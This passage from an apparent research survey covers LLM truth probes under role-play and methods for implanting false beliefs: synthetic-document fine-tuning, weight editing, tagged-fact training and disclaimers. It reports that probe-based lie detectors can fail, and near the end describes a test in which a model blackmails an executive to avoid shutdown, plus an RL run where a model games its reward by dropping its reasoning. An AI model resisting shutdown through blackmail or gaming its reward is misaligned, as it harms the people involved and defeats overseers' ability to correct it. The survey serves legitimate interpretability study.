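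The comparison is also weak because it used only two stories, and they differ from the conversations in more than how openly they are fiction. In a conversation the assistant asserts its position repeatedly over several turns, but it tells a story in one message. The larger shift after the story about a conscious model suggests that the subject matters too, perhaps because the model associates the hero with itself. A closer test would present the same claims about chakras either as the assistant's own statements or as a character's lines in a story, followed by the same questions.

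### A new role, a new belief or an unfamiliar context

Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation. They suggest that the model's representations reorganise to fit the role it is currently playing, and that its underlying knowledge need not change. The swings during the argument support this, and so does the similarity between conversations that Gemma helped write and scripts that it only received, since the context gives it the same role in both.

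The alternative is that the conversation changes what the model believes. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) proposes that both context and steering change a model's belief in "latent concepts", such as the persona it should adopt. Context supplies evidence, while steering alters the prior probability. In the simplest case,

odds after n exchanges = prior odds × Lⁿ

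where L is how many times more likely each exchange is if the persona is in play than if it is not. Suppose the prior odds that the assistant is a mystic are 1 to 1,000 and L is 3. The probability of the mystic is then about 0.07 after four exchanges, 0.42 after six and 0.87 after eight, so a gradual conversation produces a fairly sudden change. Raising the prior odds tenfold by steering would bring the change forward by about two exchanges.

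This kind of belief is compatible with role-play because it concerns which character is speaking. The competing explanation is that Gemma has come to represent statements about chakras as true of the world. A lasting change of that sort would not easily explain why the readings swing from one message to the next, or why they partly recover after a single request for self-criticism. The researchers leave open how their results relate to reports that long contexts change the beliefs models express.

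A third explanation is that the probe may be failing because it is used outside the conditions it was trained for. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes trained on statements or short conversations transferred very poorly to longer conversations where the lie came before the end. Adding a fixed closing phrase that asked the model to think about truths and lies in the conversation significantly improved transfer.

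The simplest version of this explanation does not fit Gemma's results. The probe still worked on generic facts after the same long conversations, and it could rank the answers about consciousness and chakras before those conversations, so neither the length of the context nor the unfamiliar topic was enough by itself to cause the reversal. A more specific version does fit, which is that the probe may respond partly to whether an answer agrees with what the assistant has already said. The generic questions hardly test this, because the assistant has said nothing about topics such as sound in a vacuum. The opposite-day examples only distinguish truth from obedience to one explicit rule.

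If so, a better-trained probe might still find world truth in the activations after the chakras conversation. Lampinen and colleagues did not test this directly by training a probe on factually labelled answers from other role-play conversations. The nearest evidence comes from von Klinski and colleagues, whose own probe could usually still separate true from false answers under a persona prompt. In Gemma 3 27B, the probe's AUROC was 0.992 for the conspiracy theorist persona but only 0.693 for the wizard from the Harry Potter books. They suggest that training data describe such fictional worlds so extensively that facts about them become entangled with facts about reality.

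Those tests used a single question after a short system prompt and read the activations at the end of the reply, so they don't establish how a long conversation affects truth readings. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found that prompting models to speak as historical figures changed truth readings only slightly, which also suggests that taking on a role doesn't always reverse them.

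The role and probe explanations can both be correct. The role may determine how the activations change, while the probe's training determines whether that change appears as a reversal. In Ying and colleagues' pretend-dishonest experiments, training the probe on more varied data restored its performance, which fits this account.

None of this shows that the direction influences what the model says, because Lampinen and colleagues took the readings after the answer had appeared. They did try steering, but with a different direction, trained at the token before the answer to predict whether the correct answer was "Yes". Without a conversation, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to questions about both topics. It made "No" more likely after the chakras conversation, but still favoured "Yes" after the consciousness conversation. The effect of a steering direction can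 therefore reverse with context, but the experiment doesn't show what caused the reversed readings.

The researchers also note that they tested few conversations, because each needs its own set of questions, and that they have not identified the mechanism. Asking a question may itself change Gemma's role, for example from mystic to assistant, so the readings may not show what its activations contained just before the question. The researchers advise caution about lie detectors built on such probes, because a detector that works at the start of a conversation could classify false statements as factual by the end.

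## Role-played beliefs compared with beliefs trained into the model

When a conversation changes a truth reading, the next message can change it back, as happened when Gemma switched between two sides of an argument about consciousness. Training changes the weights, so its effects carry over into every later conversation. If a developer trains a model on thousands of invented guidebooks and news articles that place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model may answer "Rome" even with no story in the prompt. That answer alone doesn't show whether the model now reasons about the world as if the tower were in Rome or has only learned to repeat a sentence.

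### Three tests of belief depth

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines belief depth as the extent to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. The paper tests whether the model uses the claim when reasoning about distantly related topics, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether its activations represent the claim in the same way as known facts. One false claim used in the tests is that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F.

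The inference questions test the claim indirectly by asking for a smart oven's code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, or a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another language model judges whether each answer fits the false claim or the true one.

To challenge the claim, the researchers tell the model that its training included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also ask it to find the errors in a text that repeats the claim, and have a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

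One test of the activations applies an ordinary truth probe, trained on general knowledge, to two statements, the implanted false claim and the real fact. The implant counts as successful only if the probe classifies the false claim as true and the real fact as false. A stricter test searches for any direction in the activations that separates implanted falsehoods from true statements.

They used 24 false claims of four kinds:

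- events after the end of the model's training data, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025;
- believable but false events before that date, such as a golfer turning down a rival league in 2022;
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane;
- egregious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

The researchers implanted each claim in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways. For prompting, another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For direct weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights so that the model completes a sentence about a subject differently, for example with "450°F". For synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where the claim is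 true. They then trained Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

| Test | Prompting | AlphaEdit | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in distant inferences | high, except for egregious claims | low | high, but lower for egregious claims |
| Resistance to challenge | falls sharply | low | mostly high, but weaker for egregious claims |
| Ordinary truth probe | mostly classifies the claim as true | mostly classifies the claim as false | mostly classifies the claim as true |
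| Search for a separating direction | finds one | finds one | fails for the most plausible claims |

The ordinary truth probe gives similar results whether a claim is in the prompt or trained into the weights. This fits Schouten and colleagues' finding that such probes partly measure whether a claim follows from the text. Prompting and training differ most when the model is challenged, because the prompted model often goes back to the real fact. A prompt can therefore change what the model reasons from, and even how a probe classifies the real fact, without removing the model's access to that fact.

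However, the difficulty of the challenge differs between the two cases. A request to answer from common sense conflicts with a system prompt that says something else, whereas the document-trained model's prompt contains no instruction to override. The difference shows that the trained claim is more persistent, but it doesn't prove that the model has lost the original fact. For example, the model trained on the false law of gravity used an inverse-cube law in physics problems but identified that law as false when asked to criticise a text about it.

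Slocum and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering, on six false claims and varied how long it reasoned. With up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, none of their methods consistently reduced its agreement with the claims. In one case, the model mentioned that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F.

The researchers searched for a separating direction in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, using 20 implanted falsehoods, 20 implanted truths and 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of these topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probes missed all the falsehoods about events after the training data and three of the five about earlier events, but detected the rest. Because the training set included implanted truths, a probe could not succeed just by recognising synthetic documents.

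When the researchers broke one of these probes down into features, some of the features that counted against truth were ones that respond to hypothetical scenarios. This could mean that the model keeps a trace of the fact that the claim isn't real, something like a frame tag. But the probe also relied on features for how normal a text seems, and the synthetic documents contain more words expressing surprise than web pages do. The probe's direction may therefore reflect how the documents were written.

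Document variety mattered most for distant inferences. With 40,000 documents in each case, simple paraphrases of one description changed direct answers almost as well as varied documents did, but were much worse at changing indirect answers. This is a reason to test an implanted claim with indirect questions as well as direct ones.

### Historical personas with false beliefs

Sturgeon, Africa and Black used similar tests to compare role-play with deeper training in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* Their 15 personas were ten historical figures, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, a language model wrote several kinds of statements, 120 of each. The main comparison is between two kinds of false statement. Persona-accepted falsehoods are ones the character would have believed, such as that a luminiferous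 aether transmits light. Persona-rejected falsehoods cover similar topics, but the character would have known they were false.

This comparison holds the statements' truth in the world fixed and varies whether the persona would accept them. Adding modern truths that the persona would have accepted or rejected makes a dataset that crosses truth in the world with truth for the persona.

The researchers induced the personas in four ways:

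- a system prompt that describes the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge;
- up to 32 biographical questions and answers that suggest who the character is without giving the name;
- fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character;
- character training, which teaches the model to prefer answers that follow a written description of the character's worldview, and then trains it on self-descriptions in the character's voice.

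When asked for details such as the speaker's name and birthplace, Llama 3.3 70B answered as the persona 100% of the time with the system prompt and 98.4% of the time after persona fine-tuning. The biographical examples were less reliable, reaching 50.4% when all 32 were used.

For comparison, the researchers tested emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. After training on bad medical advice, their Llama model gave misaligned answers to general open-ended questions 6% of the time.

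To compare probes across models, they rescaled each probe's scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1:

calibrated score = (score − mean of false) / (mean of true − mean of false)

The lift is the calibrated score after training minus the score before it. If false statements average −2 and true ones average 2, a rise from −2 to −1.8 is a lift of 0.05. To test behaviour, the researchers put a false claim in the model's own earlier message and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked follow-up questions whose answers depend on the claim.

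These are their headline results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training | Calibrated lift | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning changes what the model says far more than the probe's reading. The model often withdrew a claim while still speaking in character, so dropping the persona does not fully explain the low rate of defence. The defence rate was 64.9% for true statements that the persona would have accepted, and only 0.5% for falsehoods that the persona would have rejected.

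The three lifts are less comparable than they look. The +0.124 for character training also appears in the results as the difference between persona-accepted and persona-rejected falsehoods at layer 30. At layer 56, where the researchers measured emergent misalignment, that difference is +0.201.

The +0.28 lift for emergent misalignment is an average over only two of the thirteen categories of false statement, those with the largest lifts: denial of historical atrocities and praise for the people who committed them. The average over all thirteen is about +0.11, close to the value for character training. The 56% rate of defence, unlike the +0.28, covers all thirteen categories, including ordinary facts, for which the lift was only +0.01.

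The misaligned model also defended false claims at high rates in every category, so its behaviour partly reflects a general tendency not to back down. That tendency can't be the whole explanation, because the model defended ordinary true statements only 35% of the time. Still, the fact that it defends a claim is poor evidence that its activations represent the claim as true.

The amount of training does not seem to explain the gap between role-play and emergent misalignment. A model trained on about 7,000 in-character examples for Ada Lovelace, using the same recipe as for the misaligned model, had a lift of +0.17, compared with +0.44 for the misaligned model. It defended 3.3% of the claims, compared with 45.8% for the misaligned model. But this control covers only one character.

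### A small shift towards the persona's beliefs

On the calibrated scale, persona-accepted falsehoods scored 0.43 after persona fine-tuning, a little below the midpoint, while truths that the persona would accept scored 0.86. Role-play did not affect all falsehoods equally, however. Under a persona, the probe's scores fell for true and false statements alike, but they fell less for falsehoods that the persona would accept. Sturgeon and colleagues call the difference a protection gap:

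protection gap = change for persona-accepted falsehoods − change for persona-rejected falsehoods

For example, at layer 30 the system prompt lowered the average score by 0.91 for accepted falsehoods and by 1.88 for rejected ones, a gap of 0.97. At layer 56, the gap was 0.86 for the system prompt, 0.93 for persona fine-tuning, 0.56 for character training and 0.46 for the 32 biographical examples. These values are in the probe's raw units, so they can't be compared with the calibrated lifts. On a scale where persona-rejected falsehoods score 0 and accepted truths score 1, the gap from persona fine-tuning was only 0.08 at layer 30.

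If role-play simply added the character's verdict to the truth reading, modern truths the character would reject would also get lower readings than truths the character would accept. Prompting, biographical examples and persona fine-tuning had no significant effect of this kind. Character training did, with a calibrated difference of 0.146 at layer 56, and the resulting models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. So character training may make some falsehoods read as more true and some truths as less true, while lighter role-play mainly affects some falsehoods, which read as less false. The evidence on truths is weaker, because the researchers did not match the accepted and rejected truths by topic.

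A separate probe for what the persona would endorse distinguished accepted from rejected falsehoods with 95.2% accuracy. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003), as one would expect of two random directions. These results seem to support separate signals for truth in a frame and truth in the world, but a classifier might tell the two groups of statements apart by their wording, because the accepted ones are outdated theories and common errors of the period, while the rejected ones include invented events. Comparing the probe with a classifier that sees only the text, as Garg recommends, would help settle this.

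Several other results make the probe readings hard to interpret:

- **The biography may not need to match.** In Llama, the average gap was 0.88 with the right character's biography, 0.67 with facts from other characters' biographies and 0.33 with general facts in an encyclopedic style. Much of the effect therefore does not depend on the particular persona. In Qwen3-8B, by contrast, only the matching biography produced a positive gap.
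- **The format matters.** The researchers trained the probe on plain sentences and applied it to chat messages. In Llama, it ranked true chat statements above false ones with an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56 but was at chance in layers 24 to 30. This makes the results from layer 30 less trustworthy, including the biography comparison.
- **Training can rotate the truth direction.** The cosine between the probes before and after training was about 0.97 for persona fine-tuning, 0.58 for emergent misalignment and 0.40 for character training. With the original probe, the difference of 0.201 for character training at layer 56 fell to 0.04. It rose to 0.39 when the researchers kept the original direction and recalibrated the scale, so some of the drop came from calibration.
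- **The probe may track likelihood or coherence.** Outdated theories appear in real books as serious claims, which could raise their scores whatever the model takes to be true.

Probe scores are still somewhat informative about behaviour. Persona-tuned models defended statements about 7% of the time when the probe score was one standard deviation below average, and 27% of the time when it was one standard deviation above.

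Persona prompts have a small effect, whereas Slocum and colleagues found that prompting can reverse a truth probe's output. This is probably because their prompts assert a particular claim and argue for it, while a persona prompt describes a character and leaves the model to work out what that character believes. The statement's position is a less likely explanation, because Sturgeon and colleagues found similar results when they moved the statements from the user's message to the model's own.

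### Training a model to accept what the prompt says

Putting a claim in the prompt requires no new training, but the model may treat the claim as something it has only been told. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to accept any fact placed in a special tag. They wrote about 10,000 false facts and generated documents that treat each one as true. They put a tag stating the fact before each document and trained the model to predict the document but not the tag. They then put new facts in the tag and used the model as an ordinary assistant.

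The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of answers that rely on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new facts, it was 9% for the original Qwen3-8B, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. In a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, up to about 90% of answers relied on the fact, but no more than 20% did so without citing the prompt.

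To look for signs that a model registers a fact as false, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens. It turns the activations at a middle layer into a ranking of the words they would make more likely in the output. For each layer l, the researchers fit a matrix J_l that approximates how changes to that layer's vector h_l affect the vector at the final layer. They then apply the model's usual last step, which rescales the vector and multiplies it by a matrix W with one row per token:

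word scores = W · norm(J_l h_l)

They count how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens are words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. A value of 0.5 means one such word for every two readings, on average.

At the end of the tag, the original model scored 0.534 for false facts and 0.007 for true ones, so it represented the false facts as false before it was asked any question. The model trained on tagged facts scored 0.013 for false facts and 0.010 for true ones. Models trained in the ordinary way on documents about one false fact scored 0.006 for that fact and 0.324 for the false facts that other models had learned. Under two rounds of pushback, the original model maintained the tagged fact in 0.6% of conversations, while the model trained on tagged facts did so in 47%.

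A low score does not show that the model represents the fact as true. The lens measures only particular words, and training could make those words less prominent without changing the rest of the representation. There is some evidence of this: training also lowered the scores for false statements that appeared in the system prompt without the tag, from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained models. The scores also did not predict which facts the tag-trained model would keep under pushback. However, fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same results, so an outdated lens does not explain them.

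The researchers then added reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when it relied on the tagged fact and never named the tag or prompt as the source, even in its reasoning. This raised the belief rate, but the reward is nearly the same as the measure of belief. Sutradhar and Roger warn that the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more than before. In one of their failed runs, for example, the model almost stopped writing out its reasoning, and its belief rate reached 1.0.

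They tried to guard against this by testing different kinds of questions and by leaving the lens out of the reward. After reinforcement learning, the model was less likely to stand by facts with higher falsity scores when challenged, with a rank correlation of −0.37. This modestly supports the lens, but it doesn't remove the worry about the trained behaviour.

The researchers also tried the method in a simulated office where the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. A tagged statement that the scenario was a real deployment made no clear difference. The reward-trained 27-billion-parameter model blackmailed the executive in 8 of 120 runs with the tag and 13 of 120 without it.

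### Telling real things from invented ones

Training on confident documents about unreal things might weaken a model's sense of what exists. Sutradhar and Roger tested this with a sentence-completion task that they took from Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues' *Grafting* (2026), a project on moving model beliefs between versions of a model. The task asks whether something is real or fictional and begins the answer with "It is". The score is

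p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

where P is the probability that the model gives to each word as the next one. The researchers compared 24 real things with 24 well-known fictions, such as Hogwarts, and another 24 real things with 24 new inventions, such as a mineral called orrenite. Reality separation is the average p for the real things minus the average for the unreal ones.

| Model | Separation, known fiction | Separation, new inventions | Average p for new inventions |
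|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.992 | 0.938 | 0.008 |
| Trained on one false fact | 0.925 | 0.620 | 0.343 |
| Trained on tagged facts | 0.985 | 0.842 | 0.116 |

The row for training on one false fact averages 25 separate models. Real things kept a high score in every model, so almost all the damage was that the models accepted unfamiliar made-up things. *What happens when you train models on false facts* similarly reports that truth-probe readings for control beliefs in Llama-3 8B stayed largely stable after such training.

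A test of the implanted fact would miss this kind of spread. A model trained to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome could still recognise that Hogwarts is fictional and Edinburgh is real, yet become more willing to accept a mineral that nobody has discovered as real. Tagged training did less damage, perhaps because the model could attribute the false material to the tag. But the tagged training data also included true facts in the tag and ordinary questions with the original model's answers, which may explain part of the difference.

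### Training on documents marked as false

Labelling training documents as false is an obvious precaution for a developer who wants a model to know about a falsehood without accepting it. Penman (2026) tested this in Qwen3-8B in *Epistemic Goggles*. One set of about 10,000 documents describes the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and another describes an invented dentist in Portland. In the labelled versions, strongly worded notices before and after each document state that its contents are untrue. Penman also used smaller sets of documents about 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented things.

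The table gives the share of answers that treated the content as false after training.

| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Other inventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without labels | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Documents labelled false | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Documents without labels, with edited gradients | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The labels helped little or not at all. For the dentist, the model rejected the content less often with labels than without them, although results without labels varied widely between runs. As Penman notes, Slocum and colleagues had already observed that disclaimers at the start of training documents do little to prevent belief. They also found little difference between documents that cited real institutions, invented ones or none. Weak signs of unreliability seem to have little effect, and even an explicit denial failed to prevent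 belief in Penman's experiments.

The same model can follow such a notice when the document is in its prompt, where attention can carry the notice forward to the answer. After training, the notice is no longer in the input, so it can affect the answer only through what the weights have absorbed.

The training objective does little to make the weights reflect the notice. It rewards the model for predicting the words of each document, and most of those words describe Sheeran's victory as real. A weight change that makes the model more likely to predict the victory in every context improves these predictions about as much as one that does so only after a notice. Penman suggests that the notice may also have less effect because it has far fewer tokens than the rest of the document.

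Sutradhar and Roger's experiments show that training can tie a claim to a label under other conditions. At their lowest learning rate, the model accepted false facts when a tag stated them but did not become more likely to assert them without the tag. At higher rates, it asserted them without the tag too. Unlike a disclaimer, their tag states what the document is about to claim, so using it makes the document easier to predict. They also trained the model on ordinary questions with no tag. When they left these out, the model asserted many more of the false claims in answers without a tag.

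Penman's alternative is to change how the model learns from the document and leave the text alone. The method trains small matrices A and B that add to a layer's fixed weights W:

output = Wx + BAx

Ordinary training adjusts A and B using gradients, which indicate how each change would affect the prediction error. Penman's module, Goggles, is a set of small networks that take the activations and gradients as input and add a correction to each gradient. Penman trained the module by running many short fine-tuning sessions with these corrections applied. The module learned to make the fine-tuned model answer like a second copy of the model that had the document in its prompt, along with a notice that the document was fictional. The fine-tuned model was not given the notice, so the module in effect put the fictional frame into the weights instead of the prompt.

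The module then worked on new documents without further training, as the table shows. It did little damage to the model's real knowledge of related topics. A second version taught the model that the documents came from a safety test by Redwood Research. On questions about the dentist, the model mentioned this source in 79% of the answers that rejected the claim, and it never did so on neutral questions. So the model seems able to recall the frame when the false content comes up, without applying it to everything it says.

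The module needs about 190 hours of processing on high-end chips for each frame and model configuration, and it stops working if the later fine-tuning uses a lower learning rate than the module's own training did. A simpler method, which trains the model directly on answers from a copy that was given the notice, worked at least as well for Sheeran and the dentist, but it needs new questions and answers for every subject.

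Penman judged all these models by their answers and did not use a truth probe. The results show that training can make a model report a frame when its content comes up. They don't show whether the model's activations keep that content separate from real knowledge or the model has just learned to add "this is fictional" to its answers. Questions that depend on Sheeran's supposed victory without mentioning it, like the bakery questions about oven temperature, would be a harder test.

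## Fictional worlds that contradict what the model knows

Unlike training on invented documents, putting a story in the prompt doesn't change the model's weights. To answer questions about a story in which the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the model therefore has to work out the situation from the text and let it override what it learned in training. If the question is about the real world and the story is still in the prompt, the model has to set the story aside and answer from what it learned in training.

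### Keeping track of a described situation

Most research on how models follow a text uses situations that the models' weights hold no facts about, such as which box a book is in. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, gave early evidence that models keep an updatable record of such a situation. They fine-tuned two early transformers, BART and T5, on texts that list the contents of seven beakers and then give instructions to pour, drain or mix them. A linear probe on the vectors for a beaker's initial description recovered its final contents about 75% of the time.

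They also tested whether the models use this information. One text described draining the first beaker, and another described draining the second. The researchers copied the vectors for the second beaker from the model's run on the second text into its run on the first, which should make the model treat both beakers as empty. T5 then wrote instructions consistent with two empty beakers 75% of the time, compared with 38% and 29% for the two original texts.

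*Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) showed that the probe had succeeded mainly on easy cases. In 63% of cases, the beaker's contents were the same as at the start. In another 25%, a beaker that had held liquid ended up empty, which a word like "drain" reveals. On the remaining 12%, the probe was right only 3.1% of the time. The copying experiment has a similar limitation because it involved only emptied beakers.

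Kim and Schuster's own test describes seven boxes and up to twelve operations that add, remove or move objects. Of the models they compared, only GPT-3.5, whose training included a lot of code, consistently did better than guessing among the objects mentioned with the box. Later work found that much smaller models can track objects when the text reads more like a story. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) compared the probabilities that models gave to the right and wrong final locations of an object. A model with 410 million parameters matched human readers, who chose correctly 79% of the time under a time limit. Two models of about 70 billion parameters were nearly perfect even on the most complicated stories. Replacing the objects' names with nonsense words made little difference, so the models weren't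 relying on knowledge of where such objects usually are.

A model can answer these questions without updating a full description of the situation as it reads. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained probes on CodeLlama-13B at the last token of prompts ending in "Box 1 contains the". Probes for whether a mentioned object was in the box in question were almost 90% accurate, where chance is 50%. Probes for which of the seven boxes held each object stayed below 30%, where chance is about 12%. They also failed to decode updated box contents from the sentences describing the changes. They conclude that the model gathers the relevant statements only once the question names the box.

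Differences in network design may partly explain why these results differ from the beaker results. BART and T5 read the input in both directions, so their vectors for a beaker's first description can include information about later events, which CodeLlama's vectors can't. When someone removes an object, CodeLlama seems to attach a tag that suppresses the object's name as an answer, whichever box the question is about, and this shortcut causes errors.

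If models treat the tower story in the same way, they may have no vector that records where everything is in the story, and may retrieve "Rome" only when asked. That would fit the selector hypothesis, in which the model chooses between frames when it reaches the question. But the box texts contain only one frame, so models reading them never have to choose.

### Premises that contradict memory

In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023) tested how language models handle a premise that conflicts with ordinary knowledge. A typical item reads "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them. Families would feed cats with", and they compared the probabilities that each model gave "cabbages" and "fish" as the next word. In another version the second sentence begins "In reality, families feed cats with", so the right answer is "fish". The table gives the percentage of 10,720 generated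 items on which each model gave the higher probability to the word that fits the false premise, here "cabbages".

| Model | No premise | True premise | False premise | False premise, then "In reality" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 31.5 | 29.5 | 53.7 | 51.9 |
| GPT-3 | 14.7 | 2.5 | 71.3 | 28.0 |
| BERT | 35.2 | 14.3 | 34.2 | 39.4 |
| RoBERTa | 47.2 | 26.5 | 61.4 | 57.3 |
| MPNet | 36.6 | 15.6 | 66.9 | 58.1 |

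Every model preferred "cabbages" more often after the false premise than after a true one ("Because cats are carnivores"). The phrase "In reality" should have lowered this preference, but it had little or no effect in four of the five models. Their apparent success with the false premise probably came from the word "vegetarians", which makes "cabbages" more likely whether the text describes the imagined world or the real one.

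GPT-3 responded to "In reality", but it still preferred "cabbages" almost twice as often as it did with no premise. The supposition therefore affected its statements about the real world, a failure of quarantine. On a smaller set of items from a psychology experiment, "In reality" lowered GPT-3's preference only from 68.8% to 56.2%.

A further experiment replaced the cats with "the pets", about which the model has no specific knowledge. "If the pets were vegetarians" implies that they aren't, so the continuation "In fact, people feed the pets with" should end in "fish". GPT-3 preferred "fish", or the equivalent word in other items, 47.6% of the time after this kind of premise, compared with 32.2% after "Because the pets are vegetarians" and 73.8% with no premise. It was therefore somewhat sensitive to the grammar of the supposition, but the presence of the word "vegetarians" had a larger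 effect.

The models preferred the counterfactual answer more strongly on items where their world knowledge was stronger, although one might expect well-known facts to be the hardest to override. Li, Yu and Ettinger suggest that facts common in the training text may also be common in suppositions there, which would let a model succeed partly by memorisation.

These models date from 2022 or earlier. Minder, Du and colleagues gave newer models a comparable test in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024). Each prompt contains a false passage, such as one in which London is the capital of France, and an instruction either to ignore the passage or to answer only from it. An item counts as correct only if the model gives the right answer under both instructions. With ten worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got about 88% of items right. After fine-tuning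 on the task, versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 reached 85–95%.

The scoring is stricter than Li, Yu and Ettinger's, but an explicit instruction is easier to follow than the implication of "if the pets were". Accuracy fell when the answer required a further inference. For example, the model might be told that London is the capital of France and that Tunis is in the same country as London, then asked which country Tunis is in. The drop was small for the fine-tuned Llama model and large for the one given only examples.

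Memory also helps models understand texts that agree with it. *SYNTHWORLDS* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) copies a network of 161,000 real facts and changes the names, so that Geoffrey Hinton might become Caleb Ardent. Both versions support the same chains of reasoning, but models did better with the real names. Letting them look up the documents reduced this advantage without removing it. A model may therefore follow a story less well than its performance on factual texts suggests. Renaming only removes the help from memory, whereas in a story that moves the Eiffel Tower, the remembered answer is wrong.

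### Copying against recall

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) examines the internal workings of two models when a prompt contradicts a fact they learned in training. The prompts have the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) favoured the remembered answer, "Apple" in this example, in 4% of 10,000 prompts, and Pythia-6.9B did so in 30%.

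Ortu and colleagues took the matrix that turns a model's final vector into word scores, applied it to the output of each component of the network, and calculated

Δ = score for "Google" − score for "Apple"

A component with a positive Δ favours the text, and one with a negative Δ favours memory. In GPT-2, attention contributed more to the difference than the feed-forward networks did, mostly in the later layers. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. A few copied "Google" from the earlier sentence, while two others, in the last two layers, accounted for about 70% of the total negative Δ.

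Those two heads attended to "Google" and lowered its score, rather than retrieving "Apple". If "Google" has a score of 15 and "Apple" has 14, a head that subtracts 2 from "Google" makes "Apple" the answer without adding any information about who developed the iPhone. Multiplying these heads' attention to the false word by five raised the share of remembered answers from 4% to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia also produced 50%.

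Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiments and found that GPT-2 failed to complete almost half of its prompts correctly even without the false sentence. After they removed such prompts, the main results held in both models. But further tests suggest that these heads control copying rather than switch between frames.

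Replacing "Redefine" with "Fact Check" slightly reduced the share of remembered answers, from 5.0% to 3.4%. It should have increased the share if GPT-2 treated "Redefine" as introducing a supposition. Whether the prompt repeated the false sentence word for word mattered much more. When the researchers ended the prompt with a question instead, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:", the share rose to 50%, about the same as when they strengthened the two heads. Doing both almost eliminated the false answers, but on more than 1,300 of 4,329 prompts GPT-2 then gave an answer that was neither the remembered one nor the one in the text. This fits the finding that the heads suppress copying without recalling the fact.

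The effect of strengthening the heads also varied by topic, with remembered answers becoming the majority only for cars, electronics and telecoms. Cars and electronics together supplied more than half the prompts, and many of their product names contain the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found only one head that strongly favoured the text. Switching it off, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured memory, raised the share of remembered answers only from 15% to 22%. Either the choice between the text and memory depends on more components in the larger model, or the scoring method misses the ones that matter.

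### One direction that selects the source

Minder and colleagues' test is better suited to finding a selector, because it changes only the instruction, not the passage or the question. They ran the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with each instruction and copied attention outputs at the last token from one run into the other. Copying the outputs of layers 12 to 16, out of 32, was enough to change the answer from "London" to "Paris" or back. When the copied outputs came from the run whose instruction called for "London", the probability of that answer stayed low until after layer 24. The earlier layers therefore seem to carry the instruction, and later ones seem to retrieve the answer.

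They then searched layer 16 for a single direction whose exchange between runs had the same effect. Finally, they removed the instruction from the prompt and set the vector's position along this direction by hand:

h_new = h − (u·h)u + c·u

Here u is the direction, with a length of one, and c is the chosen position along it. The researchers used c = 6 to make the model follow the passage and c = −6 to make it follow memory. If the vector's original position along u is 2, setting c to −6 moves the vector by −8 along u and leaves the rest of it unchanged.

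With this control, the fine-tuned model gave both correct answers on 83% of items, compared with 95% when it had written instructions. With the same direction, the standard instruction-tuned model, which had not been trained on the task, reached 73%, well above its score with written instructions. In the base model, the direction failed completely without worked examples but was very effective with them. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Versions of the Llama model whose positions along the direction differed more between the two instructions tended to do the task better, with a correlation of 0.91.

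These results are close to what the selector hypothesis predicts. The researchers used the same two values of c for every question, so the value must affect which answer the model retrieves rather than contain an answer such as "Paris" or "London". One of the two answers is also a fact the model remembers, which is rarely the case in Steele and colleagues' tests.

However, the direction selects a source of information, and a source is different from a frame. The two coincide in Minder and colleagues' task but not in general, as questions about the tower show:

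| Question | Frame | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the tower in the novel? | story | the prompt |
| Where is the tower really? | reality | memory |
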